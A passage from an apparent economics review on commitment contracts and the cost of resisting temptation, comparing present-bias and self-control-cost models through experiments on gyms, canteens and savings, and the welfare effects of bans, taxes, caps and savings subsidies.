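Dean and McNeill (2015) linked people's preferences between menus of work contracts to the contracts they later chose. According to Toussaert, they found no evidence of a preference for commitment. They were studying how uncertainty makes people want larger menus, and a contract may not tempt people as gossip does. Still, their result is a reason not to treat the 36 and 38 per cent in the other experiments as the share of people who are self-control types in general, because the researchers in those experiments set out to find something tempting.

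### When somebody else removes the burger

In all these experiments, people choose a menu before they face the temptation, so a sophisticated present-biased person and someone for whom resisting temptation takes effort may both choose the shorter menu. In *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, Krawczyk and Woźny study what happens when someone else shortens the menu just as people are choosing from it.

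If a stranger takes the brownie off the canteen counter on Tuesday, a present-biased person who was about to eat it should be annoyed, while a self-control type should be grateful because they no longer have to resist it. If the self-control type likes to return favours, they should also be willing to reward the stranger.

Krawczyk and Woźny offered people a free lunch of either a burger, which others had rated as much more tempting, or a healthier turkey dish. Each participant decided whether another person would get the burger, the turkey or a choice between them. Participants also decided how to reward someone who made each decision for them, picked a dish if they had a choice, and said whether they wanted to commit to a dish for a later session. Substantial minorities restricted their own future lunch, restricted someone else's, or rewarded a person who restricted theirs, and these groups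 largely overlapped. Whether participants were hungry or had just eaten made no difference to their wish to commit.

Krawczyk and Woźny conclude that costly self-control fits these results better than time inconsistency. The rewards do fit costly self-control, but they could have other explanations. Someone who planned to eat the turkey anyway loses nothing when the burger is removed, and may reward a stranger for caring about their health. Someone who believes people should eat well might also restrict their own lunch options and other people's, and approve when someone does the same for them, even if they find the burger easy to resist.

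The earlier studies they describe don't show a general liking for such restrictions. Kataria and colleagues (2014) found that people punished others who narrowed their choice of gambles, unless they knew that the removed gamble would have failed. Le Lec and Tarroux (2015) had people choose between menus of websites to explore during the session. When choosing for themselves, people typically preferred to have unwanted sites removed. When choosing for another participant whose preferences they knew, most chose the larger menu even if it added nothing that person liked better. Uhl (2013) paid people for turning up early in the morning and found that they were about as willing to bind others as to bind themselves. However, people who did one were no more likely to do the other.

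## Who pays for commitment

Economists have offered commitment to many savers, drinkers and dieters, who have months in which they might give in, compared with less than two hours in the story experiment. The question is again whether only people who expect to lapse take it, as present bias predicts, or whether people who expect to resist take it too.

The two theories also disagree about which kinds of commitment help. Suppose the canteen keeps the brownie on the counter but charges anyone who eats it a fine worth 2 units of utility. Someone who refuses a brownie with a v of 3 ends with 7. If the fine arrives next month and the brownie looks as good as ever on the day, they still eat the apple, and resisting still lowers their utility by 3. The fine helps them only if thinking about it makes the brownie less tempting. If it lowers the brownie's v to 1, the menu is worth 9, compared with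 10 if the canteen removed the brownie. Many field studies offer delayed penalties or conditional payments, which can hold back someone who would otherwise lapse but may do little for someone who resists anyway. These studies test present bias more directly than they test temptation costs.

### What people will give up

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to divide tedious work between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. People were much more present-biased about work than about money. When the researchers offered to bind them to a plan made in advance, 59 per cent accepted. As the present-bias model predicts, those who had shown more present bias were more likely to want a commitment that would really bind them. But almost nobody was willing to pay 25 cents for it.

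*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for why demand for commitment collapses at a small price. If commitment is worth roughly nothing to most people, and they misjudge its value slightly, many will accept it for free but nearly all will refuse to pay for it. Present-biased people may also have good reasons to refuse, as the gym example below shows.

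Some people give up money for commitment. Schilbach (2019) offered low-income workers in India either an unconditional payment or the same sum on condition that they stayed sober. Between 31 and 55 per cent preferred the condition, depending on the terms, and demand did not fall sharply when choosing it meant giving up money. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers choose a contract that paid the same as the usual one if they met a target and less if they missed it. Workers whose output jumped most around payday were more likely to choose it, and they chose it more often as they gained experience. Experience should make mistaken choices rarer, so this is some of the better evidence that people who lapse know they do and want help.

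Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) found a weaker version of the same link among customers of a Philippine bank. Of those offered an account that restricted withdrawals, 28 per cent opened one, and women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to do so. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their own future phone use, and the limits substantially reduced that use. This suggests that many users would otherwise have used their phones more than they wanted, though we can infer little from it about the effort of people who already keep to their plans.

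In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2019) let low-income bank clients choose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. One explanation is that they underestimated their present bias and chose penalties too small to overcome it.

Whether people accept a commitment contract also depends on whose money is at stake. Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of these contracts and found lower demand when participants had to risk their own money. When researchers provided the money, an average of 44 per cent accepted. Only 17 of the 33 studies mentioned that people might accept for reasons such as confusion or a wish to please the researcher.

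### People who were already eating well

Several studies have found that people who take commitment have a better record than those who don't, the opposite of what we would expect if commitment mainly attracted people who lapse.

For *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger ran two home grocery delivery programmes. Customers chose ten of twenty foods in advance and could later exchange up to four of them. Many did, and they tended to switch to less healthy food. When the researchers offered to bind customers to their advance choices, about half accepted, but those who had changed their orders most were the least likely to accept. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less aware of them. Some of the consistent customers may also have accepted because keeping to their orders had taken effort that they wanted to avoid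 next time. Their order histories would look the same if it had taken no effort.

In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) repeated the exercise in a college canteen in Bavaria. Once a week for three weeks, 73 students ordered lunch for that day and for the same day a week later from the full menu of about 25 dishes. The researchers drew one of each student's orders at random and served it. In the second week they let students give up the option to reorder on the day, and 52 per cent did.

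Their comparison uses choices that students made before they knew of this offer. When students ordered on the day instead of a week ahead, they switched to main dishes with a smaller share of fruit and vegetables, but also to healthier desserts. Among those who later committed, the share of fruit and vegetables in desserts rose from 24 to 41 per cent, compared with a rise from 28 to 33 per cent among the others. Danzer and Zeidler conclude that the committers were already controlling themselves by making up for a heavy main dish. They see the others as present-biased and at least partly unaware of it.

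That conclusion is too confident for a sample of 38 committers and 35 others. In the statistical model, the committers' shift towards healthy desserts was 0.92 and the others' was 0.28, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.4, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The researchers also didn't ask students what they expected to eat or how hard they found it to choose well. A student who has fruit after a burger may be exercising self-control, or may just like the combination.

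Danzer and Zeidler report the same negative link between self-control problems and commitment in an earlier gym study by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015). They also list three studies that found a positive link, including the study of data-entry workers. All these studies differ in their commitment offers, participants and measures of self-control problems, so comparing the number on each side is not very informative.

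Toussaert's weight-loss study is the lunch experiment closest to the temptation model, because she asked people to rank menus instead of offering them a single contract. Many wanted vouchers that excluded unhealthy food. But Carrera and colleagues report that only a third of her participants gave answers fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control, and that a quarter gave answers that violated every such model at least twice.

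### Measuring who is present-biased

Claims about who commits depend on how well present bias is measured. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) provides one of the better measures. In the study, 697 Chinese high-school students split money, healthy food and unhealthy food between an earlier and a later date, once when the earlier date was a week away and again when it had arrived. The estimated beta was 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. Students who were present-biased about one kind of reward tended to be present-biased about the others, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.60. Those who were more present-biased about money or healthy food were also more likely to drink alcohol and had lower grades.

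The unhealthy food did not produce more present bias, although it should have if present bias were simply the pull of tempting things. But the students were choosing when to receive a given food, whereas at the canteen counter they choose between that food and a healthier one. This difference may help explain why Danzer and Zeidler found no relation between their students' choices about money and about lunch. Their students also showed no present bias for money, with a beta of about 1.02. Students who can save or borrow elsewhere may take whichever payment is worth more, which hides any present bias they have.

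Most experiments carry out only one of a person's choices, drawn at random. Reddinger (2025) tested whether this matters by asking workers to divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose both two days ahead and when the work was about to start. He found far more present bias when the immediate choice was certain to be carried out. If that holds generally, the food experiments have understated how often people lapse.

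A convex self-control cost predicts this, but the beta-delta formula and a linear cost don't, because in both of those, halving the chance that a choice counts halves everything at stake. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the cost of refusing a brownie is the square of its pull divided by 8. If the pull is 6, refusing costs 4.5, more than the 4 units lost by eating it, so the person gives in. If the choice counts only half the time, the pull is 3 and refusing costs about 1.1, while giving in loses an expected 2, so the person refuses. Reddinger's experiment measured present bias and wasn't designed to detect strain, but his result gives some support to the idea that resistance gets disproportionately harder as the temptation grows.

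People may also abandon plans because they are too optimistic. In a real-effort experiment, Breig, Gibson and Shrader gave participants information about their own past choices. The participants' responses ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency but were compatible with over-optimism. Someone who is merely too optimistic has no reason to want commitment, which may be one reason so few people pay for it.

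### Contracts to go to the gym less

Carrera and colleagues tested whether accepting commitment reflects a self-control problem. They offered 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8 times in the next four weeks, then repeated the offer with thresholds of 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment can never be worth more, so it should appeal only to people who want to influence their own behaviour. Sixty-four per cent chose the conditional payment at 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16.

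They also offered people $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold, and accepting one made people more likely to accept the other. Someone might conceivably want to exercise less, but a self-control problem can't explain wanting both contracts.

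The participants hadn't simply misread the question. Those who expected to go often thought they would probably meet a target for more visits and probably miss a target for fewer. Only 3.5 per cent failed a test of attention. Carrera and colleagues think people judge the value of such contracts imprecisely, or feel some pressure to say yes. Even unbiased mistakes inflate demand for a contract that few people want. If 5 per cent of people really want a contract and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14 per cent will accept it.

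A person who understands their own present bias should often refuse a penalty contract, because they will sometimes have a good reason to stay at home and will sometimes lapse despite the penalty. Suppose a gym visit brings $10 of later benefits, and the effort that day is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $12.50. The person goes when the effort costs less than $8 if their beta is 0.8, or less than $4 if it is 0.4. Now suppose they lose a $5 stake if they don't go. The table shows the value of an average day by the long-run criterion.

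| Beta | No contract | $5 at stake | Loss from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $3.84 | $3.64 | $0.20 |
| 0.4 | $2.56 | $0.76 | $1.80 |

The person with a beta of 0.4 still stays at home on 52 per cent of days and pays $5 each time. A sophisticated person in either row would refuse the contract, and the one with the bigger self-control problem has more reason to refuse. A contract that forced them to go every day would be worth $3.75, helping the person with a beta of 0.4 and slightly harming the other.

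The experiment supported this. Before asking about contracts, Carrera and colleagues showed a random half of participants their attendance record. In later waves, they also told this group that earlier participants had overestimated their future visits by about one a week. The information made people less optimistic and reduced acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. If acceptance mainly reflected awareness of a self-control problem, it should have risen.

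To measure that awareness without a yes-or-no choice, the researchers asked people how much they would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If they value it at more, they are paying for the incentive to go more often. The average excess was $1.20 for each extra dollar of reward, or $1.78 for each extra visit people expected to make. These figures leave out the first dollar, for which even people who expected no change in their behaviour overpaid. The excess was larger among people whose goals exceeded their forecasts, and the information about attendance raised it by $1.36. Yet people with a larger excess were hardly more likely to accept a contract.

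When people value a gym incentive at more than they expect to earn from it, that is evidence for present bias and not for a linear self-control cost. A person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model already takes the option with the highest u + v. An extra dollar paid weeks later raises the u of going to the gym but doesn't make the sofa less tempting, so it is worth only what they expect to earn from it. A person would value it at more only if they expected to skip visits that they had earlier judged worth making.

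People also expect to lapse less than they do. Without a reward, they forecast 11.5 visits and made 7.2. When offered $7 a visit, they forecast 17.7 and made 13.3. Fitting the beta-delta model to these figures gives an average beta of 0.55 and an average believed beta of 0.84. About 35 per cent of the people who accepted and received the 12-visit contract missed its target. According to the model, those who accepted lost on average between $8 and $19, depending on the threshold, partly because they put off visits and then made too many at the end to avoid losing the money.

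### What a refused request would show

In the gym study, too, people who had gone more often in the past were more likely to accept contracts for more visits. Several explanations fit this pattern, and most do not involve the strain of resisting temptation.

Regular gym-goers risk little by signing a commitment contract, since they expect to meet the target anyway. They may accept a free contract because it makes no difference to them or because it makes them look disciplined. People who know their weaknesses may also be better at managing them, which would explain both their good record and their wish for commitment. Some people accept almost any offer. The table shows how the predictions of these explanations differ when researchers charge a price, offer the opposite contract, or refuse some requests.

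| Why a good performer accepts | If it costs something | If offered the opposite | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting is a strain | Still accepts | Refuses | Resists, with effort |
| They foresee an occasional lapse | Accepts up to the expected loss | Refuses | Lapses about as often as they predicted |
| They have nothing to lose | Refuses | Refuses | Resists easily |
| They want to look disciplined | Accepts if others will see | Refuses | Behaves as they would have anyway |
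| They are confused or like saying yes | Sometimes accepts | Often accepts | Behaves much like people who didn't ask |

To fill in the last column, researchers would have to refuse commitment at random to some of the people who ask for it, as in the story experiment. Danzer and Zeidler bound everyone who asked in their canteen study. Carrera and colleagues came closer. In the last wave of their study, they assigned the $80 payment for 12 visits to about a third of participants, whether or not they had said they wanted the contract. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it and by 4.0 among people who hadn't, so wanting the contract didn't predict who would respond to it most. But the researchers recorded visits and not effort, and the payment didn't remove the temptation to stay home, so the result provides little evidence about strain.

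To detect strain in the field, researchers would have to compare prices, expectations and lapses, as Toussaert did in the laboratory. Suppose 100 regular apple-eaters ask the canteen to take the brownie away for a day, and it refuses 50 of them at random. If 5 of the 50 eat the brownie and each loses 4 units, the average loss across the 50 is 0.4. If the 50 had each offered the equivalent of 0.4 to have it removed, occasional lapses would account for the whole price. If they had each offered 3 and had correctly predicted how rarely they would give in, lapses would explain little of the price, and the strain of resisting would be the most likely reason for the rest. The trial would also need to offer to remove something harmless, such as the fruit salad, to show how many people accept any offer.

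## Welfare effects of removing tempting options

A commitment contract usually leaves the temptation in place and adds a penalty for giving in. Removing the temptation can help more, but how much more depends on the person. The table compares four people from the running example, all of whom would choose the apple on Monday.

| Person | Eats on Tuesday | Gain from removing the brownie | Gain or loss as they see it on Tuesday |
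|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, beta 0.7 | Apple | 0 | 0 |
| Self-control cost, brownie's v of 3 | Apple | 3 | 3 |
| Present bias, beta 0.4 | Brownie | 4 | −0.8 |
| Self-control cost, brownie's v of 5 | Brownie | 4 | 4 |

The third column measures welfare by the long-run criterion for the two present-biased people and by the value of the menu for the other two. By those measures, the two who give in gain equally from having the option removed, but only one of them would agree at the counter that removing it helps. This is why Gul and Pesendorfer call removing a temptation a clear gain in their model but not in Strotz's. In a single choice, removing an option affects a Strotz agent only if they were about to take it, and it always makes the self who was about to take it worse off.

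The claim covers only options that the person would, in advance, prefer not to choose, so it doesn't apply to someone who spends all morning looking forward to a brownie. It also assumes that a person who has just lost the brownie would be pleased, which the burger experiment supports only weakly.

The disagreement between selves also causes problems for governments. Krusell and colleagues point out that policies that make present-biased people save more are easy to recommend if the government ignores what those people want today. If it gives weight to today's wishes, its own preferences become time-inconsistent too, and next year's government will undo this year's plan. In earlier work, they found that a series of well-meaning governments of this kind left people worse off than a permanent commitment to no taxes would.

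### Counting only the lapses

Suppose 100 people eat at the canteen. Ten give in to the brownie and would gain 4 each if it disappeared. Thirty, roughly the share of self-control types in the story experiment, refuse it but lose 3 each from the effort of resisting. Forty are indifferent to it. The other 20 prefer brownies and would lose 4 each if they had to eat an apple instead.

If we count only what people eat, removing the brownie gains 40 for those who lapse and loses 80 for those who like brownies, so we would keep it on the menu. Counting the strain on the 30 who refuse it adds 90, which turns a net loss of 40 into a net gain of 50. Removing it is better overall once the strain exceeds about 1.3 units per person. A value learner with only the sales records would see 30 brownies and 70 apples sold a day, and could not tell from those figures how large the strain is or which of the 30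 buyers regret their purchase.

Dekel and Lipman's result implies that the true gain is the same if those 30 people instead indulge at random on three days in four. But someone counting lapses would credit the ban with the full 3 per person if they indulge this way, and with nothing if they always refuse.

Toussaert makes the same argument about smoking bans in public places. Both kinds of model predict that a ban helps smokers who are trying to quit. If resisting temptation takes effort, a ban also helps people who have already quit, because staying off cigarettes is easier when nobody nearby is smoking. Asking people what a ban is worth to them often yields hypothetical answers, which also depend on what they can afford and may reflect misjudgments of their own self-control problems. Analysts therefore tend to count something observable, such as failed attempts to quit, and multiply it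 by the health and financial costs. This method leaves out the effort of former smokers who never relapse.

Toussaert also notes that a ban probably makes former smokers less likely to relapse. An analyst could count that benefit without assuming any cost of resisting, so the usual calculation omits only part of former smokers' gain. She shows the direction of the error but not its size, since she doesn't measure how much effort former smokers make.

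### Bans, caps and taxes

Suppose the canteen taxes the brownie instead of removing it, and the tax is worth 2.5 units of utility. The tax lowers the brownie's u but not its v if people feel it only when a later bill arrives, and lowers both if they feel it at the counter. The table shows how well off each of the four people is under each policy, again using the long-run criterion for the present-biased pair.

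| Policy | Present bias, beta 0.7 | Self-control cost, v of 3 | Present bias, beta 0.4 | Self-control cost, v of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownie on sale as usual | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Charge felt next month | 10 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Charge felt at the counter | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Brownie removed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under each of the last three policies, everyone eats the apple and nobody pays the charge, so sales figures can't show how the policies differ in their effects on welfare. The delayed charge makes the last person worse off than having no policy at all, because it leads them to resist a temptation that they were better off giving in to. The charge at the counter makes the second person better off by 2.5, even though they already ate the apple without it, because it makes the brownie less tempting.

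*Temptation in Consumption and Optimal Taxation* (Arvaniti and Sjögren, 2023) shows that a tax on a tempting good can improve welfare even if the government hands the revenue back. Suppose someone buys 4 pastries a month but would buy 10 if they gave in completely. The government taxes pastries at 10 cents each and gives everyone a flat 40 cents. The person can still afford their 4 pastries, but if they gave in, they would pay 60 cents more in tax than they get back. The tax raises welfare because it makes giving in less attractive, even though it corrects no harm that pastries do to anyone.

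In Arvaniti and Sjögren's model, the ideal policy leaves each person a single option, so there is nothing to resist. To do this through taxes, a government would need a prohibitive tax on every quantity except the right one, but it doesn't know enough about individuals to set one. Arvaniti and Sjögren therefore study a flat tax on the good combined with an income tax. They find a reason to tax earnings too, because someone tempted to spend more is also tempted to work longer hours to pay for it. That reason disappears if a contract fixes a person's hours before they shop.

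A cap may be more practical than removing a temptation entirely. If someone wants one glass of wine from a five-glass bottle and always stops there, and resisting each remaining glass lowers their welfare by 1 unit, then stopping lowers it by 4. In a bar that serves each person at most two glasses, stopping lowers it by only 1. The cap makes them better off by 3, although they never drank as much as it allows. Toussaert draws the same conclusion about caps in general. In the present-bias model, by contrast, a cap above what someone already drinks on a single evening does not benefit them.

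Gul and Pesendorfer later extended their approach to harmful addiction and concluded that taxing drugs lowers users' welfare, while prohibition may raise it. The canteen example shows how this could happen. If a delayed charge lowers the payoff by only 0.5, the person with a v of 5 still eats the brownie and ends with 5.5 instead of 6. A ban would give them 10, but only if it put the brownie out of reach. A drug that is illegal but easy to buy can still tempt people.

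### Subsidies for saving

Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith have worked out the policy results in most detail for saving, where the temptation is to spend too much now. In 2010 they proved, in a two-period model, that the best policy is to subsidise saving. They explain the gain by saying that the subsidy makes succumbing less attractive. With logarithmic utility and a longer but finite horizon, the best subsidy rises over time, and as the horizon grows very long, it becomes constant. This contrasts with a well-known result by Chamley and Judd, who found that governments should eventually stop taxing capital but gave no reason to subsidise it permanently.

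In one version of the two-period model in the 2003 working paper, the best such subsidy leads people to consume exactly what a government would choose for them. They are still worse off than if the government had chosen, because they could have spent more and had to resist doing so. Krusell and colleagues find a similar gap between a household that lives off its own farm and one that trades in a market. Both consume the same amounts in the two-period model, but the market household can borrow against its future income on better terms. It could therefore consume more now by spending everything, so resisting that temptation lowers its welfare more.

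They also simulated an infinite-horizon economy in which the government pays a constant subsidy on the wealth people carry into the next year. Beta describes how short-sighted the temptation is, and gamma describes how strong it is. The table shows three of their cases.

| | Extreme but weak temptation | Mild, moderate temptation | Mild but very strong temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.538 | 0.938 | 0.861 |
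| Gamma | 0.075 | 1.061 | 22.2 |
| Cost of resisting, as a share of consumption | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Best subsidy | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Gain from the subsidy, as a share of wealth | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.39% |
| Gain from ending all self-control problems, as a share of wealth | 6.13% | 0.32% | 0.68% |

People in the last column nearly always give in, and their main problem is that they save too little. The subsidy gives them over half of what they would gain if they had no self-control problems. People in the first column mostly hold out, but the effort of resisting hurts them, and the subsidy gives them only about a third of one per cent of the possible gain. The subsidy rates are small, but each adds about the same amount to the yearly return on savings, and over time they raise the economy's capital stock by between 1.8 and 8.4 per cent.

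Toussaert cites this work when she argues that proportional taxes and subsidies do little for people who rarely give in to temptation. That seems to conflict with the charge at the counter, which helped someone who never gave in. But the charge was almost as large as the temptation to eat the brownie, and it had no side effects on someone who was eating an apple anyway. Savers, by contrast, save more with every increase in a subsidy. The best subsidy is therefore much smaller than one that would remove most of the appeal of a spending spree, which would make them save far too much.

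If people would be better off under a stricter regime, we might expect them to buy one. Krusell and colleagues raise this issue and leave it open, though they suggest that religion might be one such product. Esteban and Miyagawa (2006), in *Temptation, self-control, and competitive nonlinear pricing*, give a partial answer. In their model, firms compete by offering menus, such as mobile phone plans with different numbers of minutes, and customers choose a menu before choosing from it. When customers are tempted to buy too much, competing firms sell them exactly the amount they would have committed to, with no self-control cost.

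Competition reduces self-control costs less for people who are tempted to buy too little. A customer of a weight-loss programme can always buy nothing and pay nothing, so every menu includes that temptation, and some customers still incur a self-control cost in resisting it. If firms can also charge people who buy nothing, as a gym does with its membership fee, the self-control cost falls to zero for everyone.

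Esteban and Miyagawa assume that designing another menu costs nothing and that customers foresee their temptations correctly. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with evidence of gym members who expected to go much more often than they did. Customers who overestimate their willpower won't look for menus that leave out tempting options.

### When the brownie is what you need

Everything so far assumes that the apple is always the better choice. Suppose that on some days the person has missed breakfast and faces a long afternoon, so the brownie is worth 16 to them and the apple still 10. Removing the brownie leaves them 6 worse off on those days. On other days, it saves someone with a v of 3 the cost of refusing, which is 3. Removal is worth it for that person if they need the brownie on fewer than one day in three. The two people who would otherwise give in gain 4 from removal on ordinary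 days, so their limit is two days in five. The present-biased person with a beta of 0.7 gains nothing on ordinary days, so even one day of needing the brownie makes removal a mistake.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula holds u fixed, so it doesn't account for the chance that the removed option would have been better. Their conclusion that removing a temptation is a clear gain therefore holds only for people who know in advance which option will be better. Many participants in the story experiment preferred to keep the choice open.

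Partial restrictions, such as the minimum savings rule that Amador, Werning and Angeletos derived for present-biased savers, can preserve some flexibility. According to Arvaniti and Sjögren, such a rule is also part of the best arrangement for savers who find it a strain to resist temptation. Suppose someone earns $100 a month and wants to spend $70 in an ordinary month, but needs to spend $90 when the car breaks down. Every $10 they could spend but don't causes 1 unit of strain, and they lose 12 units if a rule prevents them from paying for the repair. Requiring them to save at least $10 removes 1 unit of strain every month and still lets them pay for the repair.

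| Rule | Loss in an ordinary month | Loss in a repair month | Average loss, one repair in 6 months | Average loss, one repair in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| Save at least $10 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Save at least $30 | 0 | 12 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The $10 minimum is better than no rule however often the car breaks down, because the person never wants to save less than that. The stricter rule is better than the $10 minimum if the car needs a repair once every 12 months, but not if it needs one every 6 months. The strain matters here as well, because a present-biased person who would save $30 without any rule gains nothing from either minimum and loses 12 in every repair month under the stricter one.

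Compulsory pensions are the closest real-world equivalent of a minimum savings rule. In economists' models, they usually lower the welfare of people without temptation, who could have earned a better return by saving the money themselves. *Measuring Self-Control Problems* (Bucciol 2009) describes simulations in which compulsory pensions harm tempted people less, and some in which they make tempted people better off. The results depend on how strong the temptation is, so Bucciol tried to measure it.

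### What household savings suggest

Total savings alone can't separate temptation from impatience, so Bucciol looked at where American households keep their money. Someone who has to make an effort to resist spending has a reason to hold wealth in a retirement account, where they can't easily withdraw it. He left out houses, because people also buy them to live in.

In his model, a household receives an uncertain income, doesn't know how long it will live, and divides its savings between ordinary accounts and a retirement account. Before retirement it can withdraw at most half of the retirement account. Its welfare in a given year is

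u(spending) − λ × (u(everything within reach) − u(spending))

Lambda (λ) here is the cost of resisting per unit of enjoyment forgone, the same as gamma in the dual-self model. He compared the model with four averages for 1995 to 2004 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large survey of American household wealth: the ratios of ordinary savings and of retirement savings to income, each at ages 41 to 45 and 61 to 65. He then simulated 2,000 lives at a time and searched for the temptation, patience and attitude to risk that brought simulated savings closest to the real ones.

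The best fit gave a λ of about 0.19, which Bucciol reports as a "degree of relative temptation", λ/(1 + λ), of 0.16, with a standard error below 0.01. Without temptation, the model predicted 93 per cent more retirement savings at ages 61 to 65 than households had, and adding temptation reduced the excess to 24 per cent. However, a statistical test still rejected the fit of the model with temptation. The published version, *Measuring self-control problems* (2012), also reports a small but significant degree of temptation.

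Nobody has shown that desserts tempt people as money does. If they did, the self-control needed to refuse a brownie that gives 4 units of present enjoyment would lower welfare by about 0.8 units. That is much less than the 3 units in the running example, and less than the 1.3 needed to justify removing the brownie from the canteen of 100 people.

The small standard error overstates the precision of the estimate, which changes a lot when Bucciol varies his assumptions about retirement accounts. He assumed that they earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, compared with 3.4 per cent for other savings, and estimated relative temptation at 0.16. If they earn 6 per cent, less temptation is needed to explain why people use them, and the estimate falls to 0.11. At 4 per cent it rises to 0.22. The estimate is 0.08 if households can withdraw only a quarter of the account early, and 0.31 if they can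 withdraw three-quarters. On the dessert scale, these last two estimates correspond to costs of 0.4 and 1.8 for refusing the brownie, so they could support either decision about the canteen.

Other methods give similar results. Bucciol cites DeJong and Ripoll, who needed a relative temptation of about 0.07 to make a model match the behaviour of share prices and interest rates, and Huang and colleagues, who estimated about 0.21 from how household spending changes over time. These figures are not fully independent, since both studies, like Bucciol's, treat temptation as an urge to consume whatever is available.

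That assumption matters more than the choice of data. In Bucciol's formula, the household always feels tempted to spend every dollar within reach. Krusell and colleagues allow for a temptation that still gives the future some weight. In the first two columns of their table, both kinds of household multiply the value of the future by about 0.97, so they save the same amount. Yet resisting costs the household tempted to spend everything 1 per cent of its consumption, and the other only 0.05 per cent. The same saving behaviour is therefore consistent with welfare costs that differ by a factor of twenty. Bucciol's formula assumes the more extreme temptation, so it implies a larger cost for the same behaviour. It also implies that unpredictable swings in available cash can make a household better off by reducing the average cost of resisting, which is an odd result for people living on irregular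 incomes.

Not all households have the overconsumption problem that these formulas describe. In *Measuring Self-Control*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues used survey questions to measure the gap between what people want to do and what they expect to do. People who expected to consume more than they wanted had less wealth, especially in forms that are easy to spend, which is consistent with temptation. But people who expected to consume less than they wanted were about as common, and they had more wealth. A savings subsidy or minimum savings rule that helps the first group would not help the second, and might push their consumption further below what they want.

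## Measurements of what resisting temptation costs

Economists can estimate the cost of resisting temptation from household savings only if they first assume what people are tempted to do. Psychologists have tried to observe the cost more directly by asking people how they feel when a desire conflicts with a goal, testing how well they work after resisting something, and measuring how much they will pay to have a temptation removed.

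### A week of everyday desires

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, a BlackBerry to carry for a week. Seven times a day, at random moments, it prompted them to report whether they had felt a desire in the past half-hour. If they had, they also reported how strong it was, whether it conflicted with a goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

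Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink. Just over half didn't conflict with any goal. Participants tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and 70 per cent of those they didn't. Strong desires were harder to resist, with an estimated failure rate of 26 per cent for those rated "irresistible" and 11 per cent for the weakest.

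In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that people tried to resist 44 per cent of their desires to eat and failed 22 per cent of the time. They tried to resist 61 per cent of their desires to sleep and failed 15 per cent of the time. Some of this apparent success may be due to circumstances, since someone who feels sleepy at work can seldom lie down. The figures also don't measure how hard people found it to resist.

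Participants also completed a questionnaire on self-control, with items such as "I am good at resisting temptation". High scorers had fewer struggles with temptation, but they were no more successful than low scorers when they tried to resist. Compared with people one standard deviation below the average score, people one standard deviation above it had slightly weaker desires and felt less conflict about them. Even when the conflict was equally strong, they tried to resist less often (35 per cent of the time against 42). Outside raters also judged the high scorers' desires to be somewhat less problematic, so the difference isn't only in how people describe themselves.

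This may help explain why people with good records were often the ones who accepted commitment in the grocery and gym studies. Someone who arranges their week to avoid brownies rarely has to refuse one, and a commitment is another such arrangement. A sophisticated present-biased person and someone who finds resisting a strain would both have reason to make such arrangements. But high scorers may just feel less tempted, without any planning.

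Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalysed four similar datasets covering 559 people and 32,049 occasions. People with high self-control again reported weaker conflicts, and they were no less likely than others to act on desires that conflicted with their goals. They were more likely to act on desires that didn't conflict, although this pattern was clear in only two of the four datasets. Wenzel and colleagues couldn't tell whether high scorers avoid conflict deliberately or experience less of it as a by-product of good habits and planning.

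### How conflict feels

In the Würzburg study, people also rated how they felt, from very bad to very good, each time they reported a desire. Hofmann, Luhmann and colleagues (*Yes, But Are They Happy?*, 2014) used these ratings to test what they called the Puritan hypothesis, that self-control makes life joyless but satisfying. They found no support for it. People with more self-control were in a better mood on average (a correlation of 0.30) and more satisfied with their lives (0.34). People whose desires conflicted more with their goals were in a worse mood (−0.35) but just as satisfied with their lives.

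The link between conflict and mood could arise because resisting has a cost, or because unhappy people find more of their desires troubling. Comparing the same person at different moments removes part of this problem. When Wenzel and colleagues made this comparison, people felt only slightly better at moments of weaker conflict, and acting on a desire was more strongly linked to a good mood when the conflict was weak. All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned people to feel more or less conflict.

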